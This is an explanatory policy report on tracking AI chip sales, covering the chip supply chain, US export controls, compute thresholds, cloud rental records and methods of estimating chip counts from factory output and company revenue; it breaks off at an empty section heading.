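# Monitoring the sale of AI chips: how it works, what it reveals, and why the EU AI Act leaves it out

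## How AI chips reach their users, and what monitoring their sale means

Monitoring the sale of AI chips means tracking the processors that train and run artificial intelligence from factory to buyer, to learn who is acquiring large amounts of computing power. The United States already does some of this because it restricts which chips companies may sell to China. Independent researchers do it using company accounts and other public documents, and several proposed international agreements on AI depend on it. The basic reason for monitoring hardware, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains, is that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share and therefore hard to control, whereas somebody has to manufacture, ship and house a chip.

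### Chips, FLOP and H100-equivalents

An AI chip is a data-centre processor used to train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images and researchers began using for neural networks around 2010 to 2012. Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 are GPUs. Google's TPUs do the same work with a different design. Graphics cards in gaming computers use related chips, but they are not counted as AI chips here.

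These chips do arithmetic. One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single step such as multiplying two numbers, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train would keep one H100 busy for 10^10 seconds, or more than 300 years. Ten thousand H100s running at full speed would finish in under two weeks. In practice they would need about a month, because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. Training the most capable models therefore takes far more than a few dozen chips. The compute used to train them has also grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), an analysis from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think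 tank.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). A B200 counts as a little over two. An H200 counts as one because it does arithmetic no faster than an H100. Its larger and faster memory makes it better for many jobs, but H100e doesn't measure memory. US export rules use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. For an H100, that is about 1,000 times 16, or 16,000.

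### From the design to the data centre

Nvidia designs AI chips such as the H200 but has no factory, so it orders them from TSMC, a Taiwanese company that is the world's largest foundry (a manufacturer that makes chips to other companies' designs). TSMC prints the circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers, using extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands builds. Separately, a memory maker produces high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is memory chips stacked so that data can move in and out quickly. TSMC then joins the processor and the memory stacks into one component, a step called advanced packaging. Every finished AI chip needs the wafer, the memory and the packaging.

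Up to this point Nvidia is the customer. TSMC and the memory makers typically plan their production well in advance, so Nvidia orders chips and books capacity long before the chips are made. Nvidia then sells the finished chips, though not always immediately. In late 2025 it had some 700,000 unsold H200s in stock. Its buyers include server makers such as Supermicro and Dell, which build the chips into complete machines, often eight to a machine. A server maker may sell directly to a hyperscaler (a very large cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon), or to a distributor, which sells to a reseller, which sells to the company or university that uses the machine. Google's TPUs can take a much shorter path, since Google designs them, obtains TSMC's capacity through the chip company Broadcom, and runs many of them in its own data centres.

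The chip's owner need not be its user, either. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, describe how firms rent time on large clusters remotely and never import a chip. Cloud companies meter this use to bill for it, so rental records exist. But someone who looked only at sales would see the cloud company and not its customer.

Each sale along the way leaves both firms with a purchase order, an invoice and shipping papers. Publicly traded companies also publish quarterly accounts, which report sales as totals. A government learns more when the goods cross a border. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs and enforces export controls, which require a licence to send certain goods to certain countries or buyers. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the rule that governs sales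 of the H200 to China, shows some of the records the agency can draw on: licence applications, electronic export filings and records that must be kept for five years. An applicant under that rule must also report how many units of the chip have gone to customers in the United States, list any remote users based in China, Russia or six other places, and have an independent American laboratory test a sample from each shipment.

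Very little of this applies when a distributor sells to a reseller in the same country and the sale needs no licence. No authority receives a copy of the invoice. For this reason, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, proposed in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that BIS require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip.

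### Narrow at the factory, wide at the shop

The first half of this chain runs through remarkably few companies. TSMC has almost 90% of the world's capacity for leading-edge chips, by IFP's figures, and nearly all the leading American AI chips depend on its packaging process. Three firms make high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix and Micron together hold close to 80% of that market, and Samsung has most of the rest. ASML is alone in its trade. Nvidia's own weight shows in its bookings, which take up more than half of the packaging output that TSMC plans for 2026. (That is a rough guide to its share of the AI chip market, not a measurement of it.)

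Anyone who wants to know how many AI chips the world is making can therefore ask a handful of firms and check their answers against each other. The scarcest of the three inputs limits the number of finished chips, since spare wafers are no use without memory to go with them. All three inputs are sold out in 2026, so the factories' capacity is a fair guide to their output. However, a count of memory stacks alone does not show which chips were made, because the H200 and the B200 use the same kind of stack. The memory for 100,000 H200s would be enough for about 75,000 B200s.

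Some AI chips are made outside this chain. Huawei's Ascend chips come partly from SMIC, a Chinese foundry, and TSMC's records would not show how many SMIC makes. For now this production is modest. IFP estimates that the roughly one million H200s the United States might allow into China would have about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make in 2026.

After Nvidia's first sale, a chip may go through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that each of these transactions is an opportunity for smuggling. Most of them happen outside the United States, where American investigators have trouble noticing a diversion, let alone stopping it. In the resale trade inside China, a *Wall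 Street Journal* investigation of July 2024, summarised by the research organisation Epoch AI, counted more than 70 distributors active on online marketplaces. CNAS searched three such marketplaces and found 132 listings for chips that US rules barred from China. The listings that gave a stock figure for complete servers offered about 1,200 GPUs each on average, though CNAS considers these numbers patchy and probably unreliable.

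A chip factory is easier to monitor than a shell company because it is enormous, stays where it is, and has an owner with good reason to tell investors how much it is making. Shell companies are cheap to set up and easy to abandon. Chinese chip sellers have told reporters that they work with several distributors at once, buy through shell companies abroad and relabel shipments as tea or toys. The paperwork in such a trade is complete, but some of it is false. US regulations require exporters to trace the supply chain down to the end user, but the *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, finds that enforcement gaps remain and calls for stronger checks on intermediaries.

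A monitor can know fairly well how many chips there are without knowing where all of them went. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by Epoch AI of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Most of the traced chips belong to very large buyers, whose purchases are hard to miss. The other 4.5 million include chips owned by small firms, which there has been little reason to hide, and an unknown number that someone has had reason to conceal.

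Even at the narrow end of the supply chain, the number of chips is easier to establish than the customer's identity, because a foundry knows exactly how many wafers it has processed but may have been misled about who wanted them. TSMC came under US investigation for its part in making Ascend chips for Huawei.

### Three reasons to watch the sales

Most of the effort so far has gone into enforcing export controls. Enforcers need to know whether a particular chip has gone to someone who may not have it, so the most useful information is a lead, such as a named buyer, a shipment or a warehouse. BIS looks for leads in trade and licensing data, intelligence reports, industry tips, companies' own admissions and visits to the declared users abroad. Feldgoise thinks nobody should expect this to stop all smuggling, and that the aim is to find and break up the large rings. BIS is struggling to do even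 that. One estimate puts the number of advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 at more than 450,000. Part of the trouble is a lack of money. BIS's 2025 budget of $191 million covered every kind of controlled good, and CNAS calculates that the likely profits from just three reported smuggling cases were more than twice what the agency spends on enforcement.

BIS (2022) introduced the controls on 7 October 2022, restricting China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. A year later it tightened the limits, because chips that were still legal could train models almost as well as the best chips. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, but that May, under a new administration, it announced that it would not enforce the rule. Since 15 January 2026 it has considered sales of the H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China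 case by case instead of presuming refusal, on condition that China receives no more than half as many as American customers do. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the newest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. This rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for US-headquartered buyers. It also requires licences for chips going anywhere in the world if the seller knows they are for a data centre that will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power, or about 750 H100s.

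Nearly all practical experience of tracking AI chips comes from these export controls, so it is skewed towards buyers in a few countries who are hiding from one government. IFP estimates that roughly 75% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, where companies need no export licence to install chips. Even flawless export records would cover only the remaining quarter.

That matters a good deal if a regulator instead uses chip sales to find out who could train powerful models, an aim Sastry and colleagues call visibility. Their suggestions for achieving it include estimates from public information, compulsory reports from cloud companies and developers, and an international registry of AI chips, though they disagree among themselves about which of these would be desirable. A regulator with this aim can lose track of a few hundred chips, but it needs to know about the largest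 owners, most of which buy openly and legally, and which BIS has little reason to investigate. Chips are also an indirect sign of what a developer is doing, since some specialised systems do impressive things with far less computing power than the leading general models. The EU AI Act has the same aim but relies on reports from the developers themselves.

The most demanding use of monitoring would be to verify an international agreement that limits the training of advanced AI. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for doing this. Seven include a registry of where chips are and six would track production, but only two provide for detecting illegal trade in chips, which experience with export controls suggests would be the problem. They are more hopeful about new chips, arguing that the world has so few factories that inspectors could follow every chip from fabrication to a monitored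 data centre, and that governments could halt production altogether if that failed. They assess only whether this is technically feasible, not whether states or companies would accept it.

Chips that buyers already own are harder to track, because monitoring new sales does not reveal them. Under an agreement, each country would first have to declare its stock, and inspectors would then have to look for undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that search to be the first part of the system to fail. If better methods make it possible to train a dangerous model on fewer chips, inspectors will have to look for them in smaller buildings, of which there are a great many.

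## What a count of chips says about what the owner can train

Anyone who monitors chip sales has to decide how large a purchase is worth noticing. That depends on how many chips it takes to train a model of a given size, which a simple multiplication can answer:

*training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × share of that peak achieved × seconds of training*

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer that achieves 40% of an H100's 16-bit peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second and trains for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) gets about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP from each chip, so it needs roughly 3,200 chips to reach that level. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs ten times as many. California and New York use this higher level in their laws on frontier models, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn explain in *Beyond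 FLOPs*, an article from the law firm Cravath.

The table below varies the assumed length of the run, utilisation (the share of peak performance achieved) and chip. The newer chip is the GPU in Nvidia's GB200 systems. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) rates each of these GPUs at 2.53 H100e.

| Chip, utilisation and length of run | Chips for 10^25 FLOP | Chips for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
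| H100, 40%, 90 days | 3,200 | 32,000 |
| H100, 40%, 180 days | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| H100, 20%, 90 days | 6,400 | 64,000 |
| H100, 20%, 30 days | 19,000 | 190,000 |
| GB200, 40%, 90 days | 1,300 | 13,000 |
| GB200, 40%, one year | 310 | 3,100 |

The largest number in each column is about 60 times the smallest. A company competing at the frontier would rarely choose a year of training, because that is a long time to wait for a model, but a developer that wanted to avoid attention might. A developer who can train at 8-bit precision instead of 16-bit may also need only half the chips, because an H100's peak speed is about twice as high at 8-bit.

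The formula can be checked against GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. Leaked data examined by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggest that OpenAI used around 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, and Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Those numbers imply a utilisation of a little under a third, so 40% is somewhat high but fairly close.

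The right minimum also depends on the purpose of the monitoring. Four of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training above a fixed amount of compute, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Reaching those limits in 90 days at 40% utilization would take from about 320 H100s to about 320,000.

The leading developers are far above most of these numbers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power that each of five American developers was using in December 2025, with a 90% confidence interval:

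| Developer | Central estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Even SpaceXAI could have reached 10^25 FLOP in 90 days with about half of one percent of its chips. A monitor already knows that a company of this size can reach that threshold, so it learns nothing new when the company buys another 3,200 chips.

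The figure is more useful for spotting newcomers, but there are a lot of them to check. Chip companies had sold roughly 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That is enough for about 6,200 separate fleets of 3,200. The list gets much shorter if the monitor cares only about the very largest models. The biggest training run known to Epoch AI is that of Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take some 160,000 H100s for 90 days. There were enough chips in the world for about 125 fleets of that size, and most of those chips belonged to a few companies. (Epoch AI has little data on closed models released since early 2025, so there may well have been larger runs.)

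### Owners and users

The formula gives what a fleet of chips could train, but the developer using it may be renting it, so Epoch AI estimates ownership and use separately. Its *AI Chip Owners* counts a chip that a developer rents as the cloud company's. By this count, its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) finds that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power. Google alone owns about a quarter, or 5 million H100e.

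OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and in 2025 Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google. A regulator who ranked companies by the chips they had bought would count almost none for OpenAI, although Epoch AI's central estimate is that no developer used more computing power.

For Google and Meta, by contrast, chip purchases overstate the computing power available for frontier AI. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Google DeepMind shares the other half with uses such as recommender systems, the software that picks which posts and adverts people see. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, but outside analysts thought that only about half of its computing power was going to frontier AI in the middle of that year. The ranges for both labs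 in the table above are wide mostly because Epoch AI has a fair idea of how much computing power the parent companies own but a much poorer one of how they divide it up.

A developer's computing capacity can also jump without anyone buying or shipping a chip. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, which holds about 300,000 H100e, and part of the larger Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone has about a quarter as much computing power as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

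Epoch AI could not estimate chip use from sales figures alone. For OpenAI, it started from the company's disclosed data centre capacity, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier. It converted this into chips by assuming that OpenAI's new machines resembled what Nvidia was selling at the time, which gave 1.74 million H100e. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion and typical rental prices, gave 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 and 506,000 respectively.

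The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. Epoch AI relied on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. A competitor's estimate is not ideal evidence, and Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only about 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the gap.

Nvidia serves some of its most important users only indirectly. Its annual report attributes a "meaningful amount" of revenue to "one AI research and deployment company" that buys cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI takes this company to be OpenAI.

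### What cloud records would add

A cloud company knows which customer is renting its chips, what type they are, how many the customer rents at once and for how long. These details cover every term in the formula except utilisation, and they concern the company using the chips. A sales record gives only the type and number of chips. Tang and Tran add that a cloud company can adjust or cut off a customer's access in real time. Nobody can do that with a chip after selling it, unless the chip has built-in controls.

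Rental records would be most useful for developers that are too small to attract an analyst's attention. A training run of 10^25 FLOP on 3,200 rented H100s would take 90 days, or about 7 million chip-hours. At a little over $2 per chip-hour, roughly the going rate in 2024, the run would have cost about $15 million, which many companies could afford.

However, the records are only as reliable as the identity the customer gives. Tang and Tran cite reports that customers linked to China have rented chips through intermediaries in countries with permissive rules. A customer can also divide its work among several accounts. Members of the working group behind their memo estimated that if a sensitive job could be split across about ten clusters, a monitoring threshold would have to be about ten times lower to catch it. For a job of 10^25 FLOP over 90 days, that means monitoring anyone who rents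 320 H100s.

Lower thresholds reduce privacy. To recognise several accounts as one customer, a cloud company would have to compare payment details, the timing of use and other patterns across all its customers, most of whom are academics, start-ups and ordinary businesses doing nothing wrong. Some members of the working group thought this manageable, because a typical research job uses orders of magnitude less computing power than a frontier training run. That is a good argument for a threshold of thousands of chips, but a weaker one for a threshold of 320. It is weaker still if the monitor also wants to know whether the customer is training a model or just running one. Billing records don't show that, so the cloud company would need to collect much more detailed information about the job, and the working group was warier of that.

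### How US rules treat remote access

At the start of 2026, BIS did not treat cloud computing services as exports, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore often legally rent one abroad.

Congress has been working on a direct remedy, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS require licences for remote use as it does for exports. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, and it was still moving through Congress on 30 July, when the law firm Freshfields published *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, supports giving BIS this power, but its *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* criticises the Senate's text for defining cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

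BIS has found a way to regulate rented chips through rules on the hardware. Its January 2026 rule on the H200 requires Chinese buyers to screen their remote users. The November 2026 rule goes further by requiring a licence for a data centre's chips if it supplies Chinese companies with more than about 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would take a little over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the limit is fairly strict.

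That rule applies based on where the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, so renting through a foreign subsidiary does not avoid it. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, according to Morrison Foerster. The rule also covers a change of use. For example, a data centre in Malaysia that bought its chips for local customers needs a licence to rent a large share of them to a Chinese company, even though no chips are being sold. Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

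Still, the rule does not create a general record of who rents what. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers' ownership. BIS will learn about customers who apply for a licence, but those from most of the world don't need one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, and its new restrictions on remote supply concern data centres overseas. Tang and Tran's working group considered limits on foreign data centres "quite doable", because the government can attach conditions to the export of the chips. Limits are harder to impose in the United States, where most of the computing power is, because chips there have not been exported.

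### Training models and running them

The same chip can train a model or run a finished one for customers (inference). OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between inference and R&D in 2025, according to Epoch AI. In 2024, most of its R&D computing went to experiments rather than the final training runs for the models it released. If that was still true in 2025, final runs used less than a quarter of OpenAI's computing power.

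A fleet's size therefore limits what its user can train, and companies with paying customers normally stay well below that limit. A researcher at Epoch AI told Transformer that it "would be pretty irresponsible" for OpenAI to tie up around half of its GPUs for three months on a single run. But that is a commercial judgement, and a developer could change its mind without buying more chips. A monitor should include inference chips when estimating what companies could train at short notice, but needs other evidence to find out what they are training now.

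Many large owners may never train a frontier model. The five developers with the most computing power, listed in the table above, probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI doesn't attempt a full breakdown of the rest, but suggests some of it goes to smaller language-model developers, companies running models that others have published, recommender systems, and models for images, biology and robotics.

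The count should include inference chips, because a model that works through a problem at length, or tries many answers and picks the best, can do things that its training compute would not predict. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing compute thresholds and finds that all of them depend on training compute and none attaches any duty to inference. A record of chips does at least include the hardware that makes heavy inference possible.

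A count in H100e measures that hardware badly, however, because inference often depends more on memory and on how fast chips can pass data to each other than on arithmetic. A fleet of H200s may serve many more users than one would expect from its H100e figure. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a separate index for inference, published in November 2026, that accounts for memory and communication.

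### Chips that new sales records would miss

A monitoring scheme that recorded every sale from 1 January 2026 would have missed the 20 million H100e that companies had already sold. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and if it kept tripling each year, those older chips would make up a third of the total after one year and a ninth after two. But most of them would still exist, and old chips can train capable models such as GPT-4. A new scheme would therefore soon be good at showing who was catching up with the frontier, but would remain poor at ruling out a training run of 10^25 FLOP on hardware bought earlier.

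American export records also don't cover Chinese-made chips, though Epoch AI estimates Huawei's sales. This gap is smaller but growing in importance. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about a million H100e, excluding smuggled chips and anything the companies rent abroad. In the preceding year, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of computing power, at least on paper, after official exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China stopped.

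China remains far behind in total computing capacity. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, according to a report of 6 November 2026 that Epoch AI summarises. In May, xAI was aiming for the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s at Colossus 2. If xAI has reached that target, Horinger has the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, which could perform 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, though Huawei's chips may achieve lower utilisation than Nvidia's. A monitor who relied entirely on American sales records would miss a site capable of training a model with 30 times the EU's threshold of training compute.

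Spreading training over many sites weakens forms of oversight that rely on finding large data centres, but it requires more hardware in total. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) therefore includes chip tracking among its recommended countermeasures.

### Getting the same ability from fewer chips

Training compute indicates what a model can do, as this report has assumed so far, but the amount needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling as researchers find more efficient methods. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates of this reduction, which range from threefold to sixtyfold each year.

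Suppose an ability takes 3,200 H100s and 90 days to train today. At the slower of those rates, a threefold fall each year, it will take about 1,100 chips next year and 120 in three years. At the sixtyfold rate, it will take about 54 chips next year and one the year after. A monitor could keep up with the slower rate for some time by lowering its threshold every year, but at the faster rate, monitoring chip sales would stop working for that ability almost as soon as it began. *The Closing Window* describes the end point as a dangerous model that someone could train on one consumer GPU, at which point governing AI through computing power would probably be infeasible.

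The leading developers still need more chips, because they have used better methods and more computing together, and the compute behind the largest models has kept growing. A count of chips is therefore much better at identifying who could train the most capable model of the day than at finding everyone who could build a model with some fixed, worrying ability. Few developers have the ever larger fleets that the most capable models need, but the number of chips needed to reach a fixed ability keeps falling, so more developers can reach it every year.

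A developer can also save most of the compute by starting from an existing model. *Beyond Training* cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list ways to reach frontier abilities while staying under a training threshold. All of them except heavier use of inference build on earlier training, for instance by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For a model of 10^25 FLOP, that would be no more than about 32 H100s for 90 days. Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, also saves compute. New York's law covers models distilled from a frontier model, whatever their own training compute. That may help a regulator who already knows about such a model, but someone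 watching chip sales would still miss it, because distillation needs no chip purchase large enough to stand out.

Critics of compute thresholds differ in how strongly they object. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn accept that the law needs clear lines, but argue that a threshold based on FLOP will always catch some harmless models and miss some risky ones. They also worry that developers may stop training just below the threshold and release a less reliable model than they would have otherwise.

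These objections matter more for a law than for monitoring. Under a law that relies on compute alone, a developer just above the threshold has duties that one just below it escapes. Someone monitoring chip sales is only deciding whom to look at next, and can use a low threshold if a second look takes little effort. If they find an unfamiliar company with 3,000 H100s, they can ask what the chips are for, and most of the time the answer will be unremarkable. The arithmetic is good enough for this purpose when the count is in the thousands, but not when it is 32, because far too many organisations have that many chips.

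## Counting chips from factory output and company accounts

There are two ways to find out how many AI chips exist. Inspectors could count the chips as factories make them, but this is so far only a proposal. Analysts can also divide the revenue that chip companies report by the price of a chip, which is roughly what Epoch AI does for the biggest sellers. Analysts don't need anyone's permission to do this, so most published figures for the world's stock of AI chips start from company accounts.

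### Watching the factories

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes monitoring chip production as one part of a system for checking that nobody has broken an agreed limit on training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of each owner's chips for records of how they had been used. A sample proves little if the owner has a secret stockpile, so the inspectors would first need to know how many chips there are.

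Shavit thinks the worldwide number of chips may be relatively easy to establish. In 2023, fewer than two dozen facilities could make chips at 14 nanometres or below. (The number labels a generation of manufacturing, and smaller means newer.) Inspectors could film the key machines continuously, much as they do in nuclear fuel production, and could learn of new factories by tracking sales of lithography equipment. A chain of custody would follow each wafer until its chips reached their owners, whose names would go into a directory. If wafers or unfinished chips went missing, the firm that last held them would be held responsible. Shavit expects an international consortium would have to run this system, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear material.

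Shavit says the chain of custody is harder to maintain once the wafers leave the factory, because more firms can cut and package chips than can print them. This is less of a problem for today's leading AI chips, since TSMC packages nearly all of them. Shavit also acknowledges that the system would miss many chips already sold.

According to *The Closing Window*, governments would find it much harder to track new chips if chip-making became less concentrated, and that change would be difficult to reverse. One possible cause is a new manufacturing method that doesn't need an enormous factory. This is unlikely soon, according to the paper, because new semiconductor processes have historically taken decades to mature.

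A more ordinary way would be for more countries to build advanced factories that outsiders cannot inspect. Estimates of Huawei's output give some idea of the result. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 Ascend chips, roughly four times the US Commerce Department's figure of 200,000. The department may have counted only chips made entirely in China, which would explain part of the gap. Still, inspectors with cameras in the factory would not disagree by this much.

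### What wafers, packaging and memory imply

Analysts can estimate a chip factory's output from its revenue. TSMC publishes its revenue for each generation of wafer, and Epoch AI divides this by an estimated price per wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, for example, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers. At $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis separately estimated roughly 385,000, so the method seems to work quite well.

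Total wafer output is a poor guide to AI chip production. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) finds that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025. Phones, PCs and networking equipment used much of the rest. AI chip production could therefore rise by half without changing total wafer output much.

Packaging and memory are better guides because AI chips use most of the supply. The same four designers take 80–85% of TSMC's advanced packaging, and in the second half of 2025 they used nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, but trade estimates put it at 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 a year later.

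A monitor can roughly estimate the upper limit on AI chip production from memory sales alone. Buyers spent about $35 billion on high-bandwidth memory in 2025, at somewhere between $10 and $20 per gigabyte. At $15, they would have got 2.3 billion gigabytes, enough for 16.5 million H200s (141 gigabytes each) or 8.1 million of Nvidia's newer B300s (288 gigabytes each). In computing power, that is 16.5 million H100e if the chips were all H200s, or roughly 20 million if they were all B300s, since a chip of the B300's generation counts as about 2.5 H100e. Companies added about 13 million H100e that year, so the estimate was a correct but loose upper limit. Inspectors at the three memory makers could count gigabytes directly instead of guessing the price.

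Factory output also differs from sales in any given quarter. Epoch AI assumes that a chip's wafer is finished about ten weeks before the sale and that packaging starts about eight weeks before. Some chips then remain unsold for much longer. Nvidia's accounts for January 2026 list $8.8 billion of finished goods, valued at production cost. If three-quarters of that was GPUs, at around $6,400 each (Epoch AI's estimated production cost for a B200), Nvidia was holding about a million GPUs that a factory count would include but a sales count would not.

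Researchers can check the two kinds of count against each other. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes converting estimated chip sales into the wafers, packaging and memory those chips would have required, then comparing the result with analysts' estimates of industry supply. If the sales estimates implied more packaging than TSMC could do, at least one of the numbers would have to be wrong.

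### Dividing revenue by price

*AI Chip Sales Documentation*, by the Epoch AI researchers You, Somala and Edelman (2025), explains how they estimate each designer's sales. Nvidia's are the easiest to estimate because it reports its revenue from computing products every quarter, which was $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. The researchers subtract a few per cent for software and cloud services, split the rest among chip models using what Nvidia's executives tell investors, and divide each model's revenue by its average price.

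The price per chip is hard to estimate because Nvidia publishes no price list and some of its revenue comes from complete servers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had earned about $126 billion from H100s and H200s outside China by October 2025. That would be 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or about 5 million at $25,000.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later supplied something to compare this with. He disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation (Hopper) and 3 million of the next (Blackwell), excluding China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. (Huang's slide actually showed 6 million Blackwells, but he was counting the two pieces of silicon in each GPU separately.)

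This is encouraging, but the Hopper figure is not an independent test. Epoch AI found an error in its code in January 2026, and correcting it raised the Hopper estimate above the number Nvidia had disclosed. Epoch AI then raised its assumed prices slightly, which brought the estimate almost back to its earlier level. The Blackwell estimate, which was about 15% too low, is a better guide to the method's accuracy.

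AMD's accounts are less helpful because they combine its Instinct AI chips with ordinary server processors, for a total of $12.6 billion in revenue in 2024. But AMD said that Instinct revenue that year was more than $5 billion. Most of it came from the MI300X, AMD's competitor to the H100. Media and analysts put the MI300X's price at $10,000–15,000. The simplest calculation divides $5 billion by each of those prices. The table also shows how the answer changes with the mix of products and buyers.

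| Assumption about AMD's $5 billion in 2024 | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Every chip sold for $15,000 | 333,000 |
| Every chip sold for $10,000 | 500,000 |
| Half the revenue came from chips at each price | 417,000 |
| 80% of the revenue came from buyers paying $10,000 and the rest from buyers paying $15,000 | 467,000 |
| $300 million came from 44,500 cheaper MI300As and the rest from chips at $10,000–15,000 | 358,000–515,000 |

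The last row allows for El Capitan, an American government supercomputer that uses 44,500 MI300As, bought at an estimated $6,000–7,500 each. Cheaper chips raise the count because the same revenue represents more of them, but El Capitan's effect is small and discounts matter more. The bank Citi estimated that Microsoft was paying about $10,000 for an MI300X, and analysts attribute most of AMD's 2024 sales to Microsoft and Meta. If Meta got similar terms, the true number is probably in the upper half of the range. An analyst who assumed a price of $15,000 when every buyer was paying $10,000 would miss a third of the chips.

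The product mix became a bigger problem in 2025, when AMD introduced the MI350X at $22,000–25,000. You et al. put Instinct revenue for the third quarter at very roughly $2 billion. That could mean 80,000 new chips at $25,000 or 160,000 older ones at $12,500, and AMD doesn't disclose the split. The revenue estimate was also less certain than in 2024. For the second quarter of 2025, the researchers could only narrow AI chips' share of AMD's data-centre sales to between 25% and 40%.

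### Google, Amazon and Huawei

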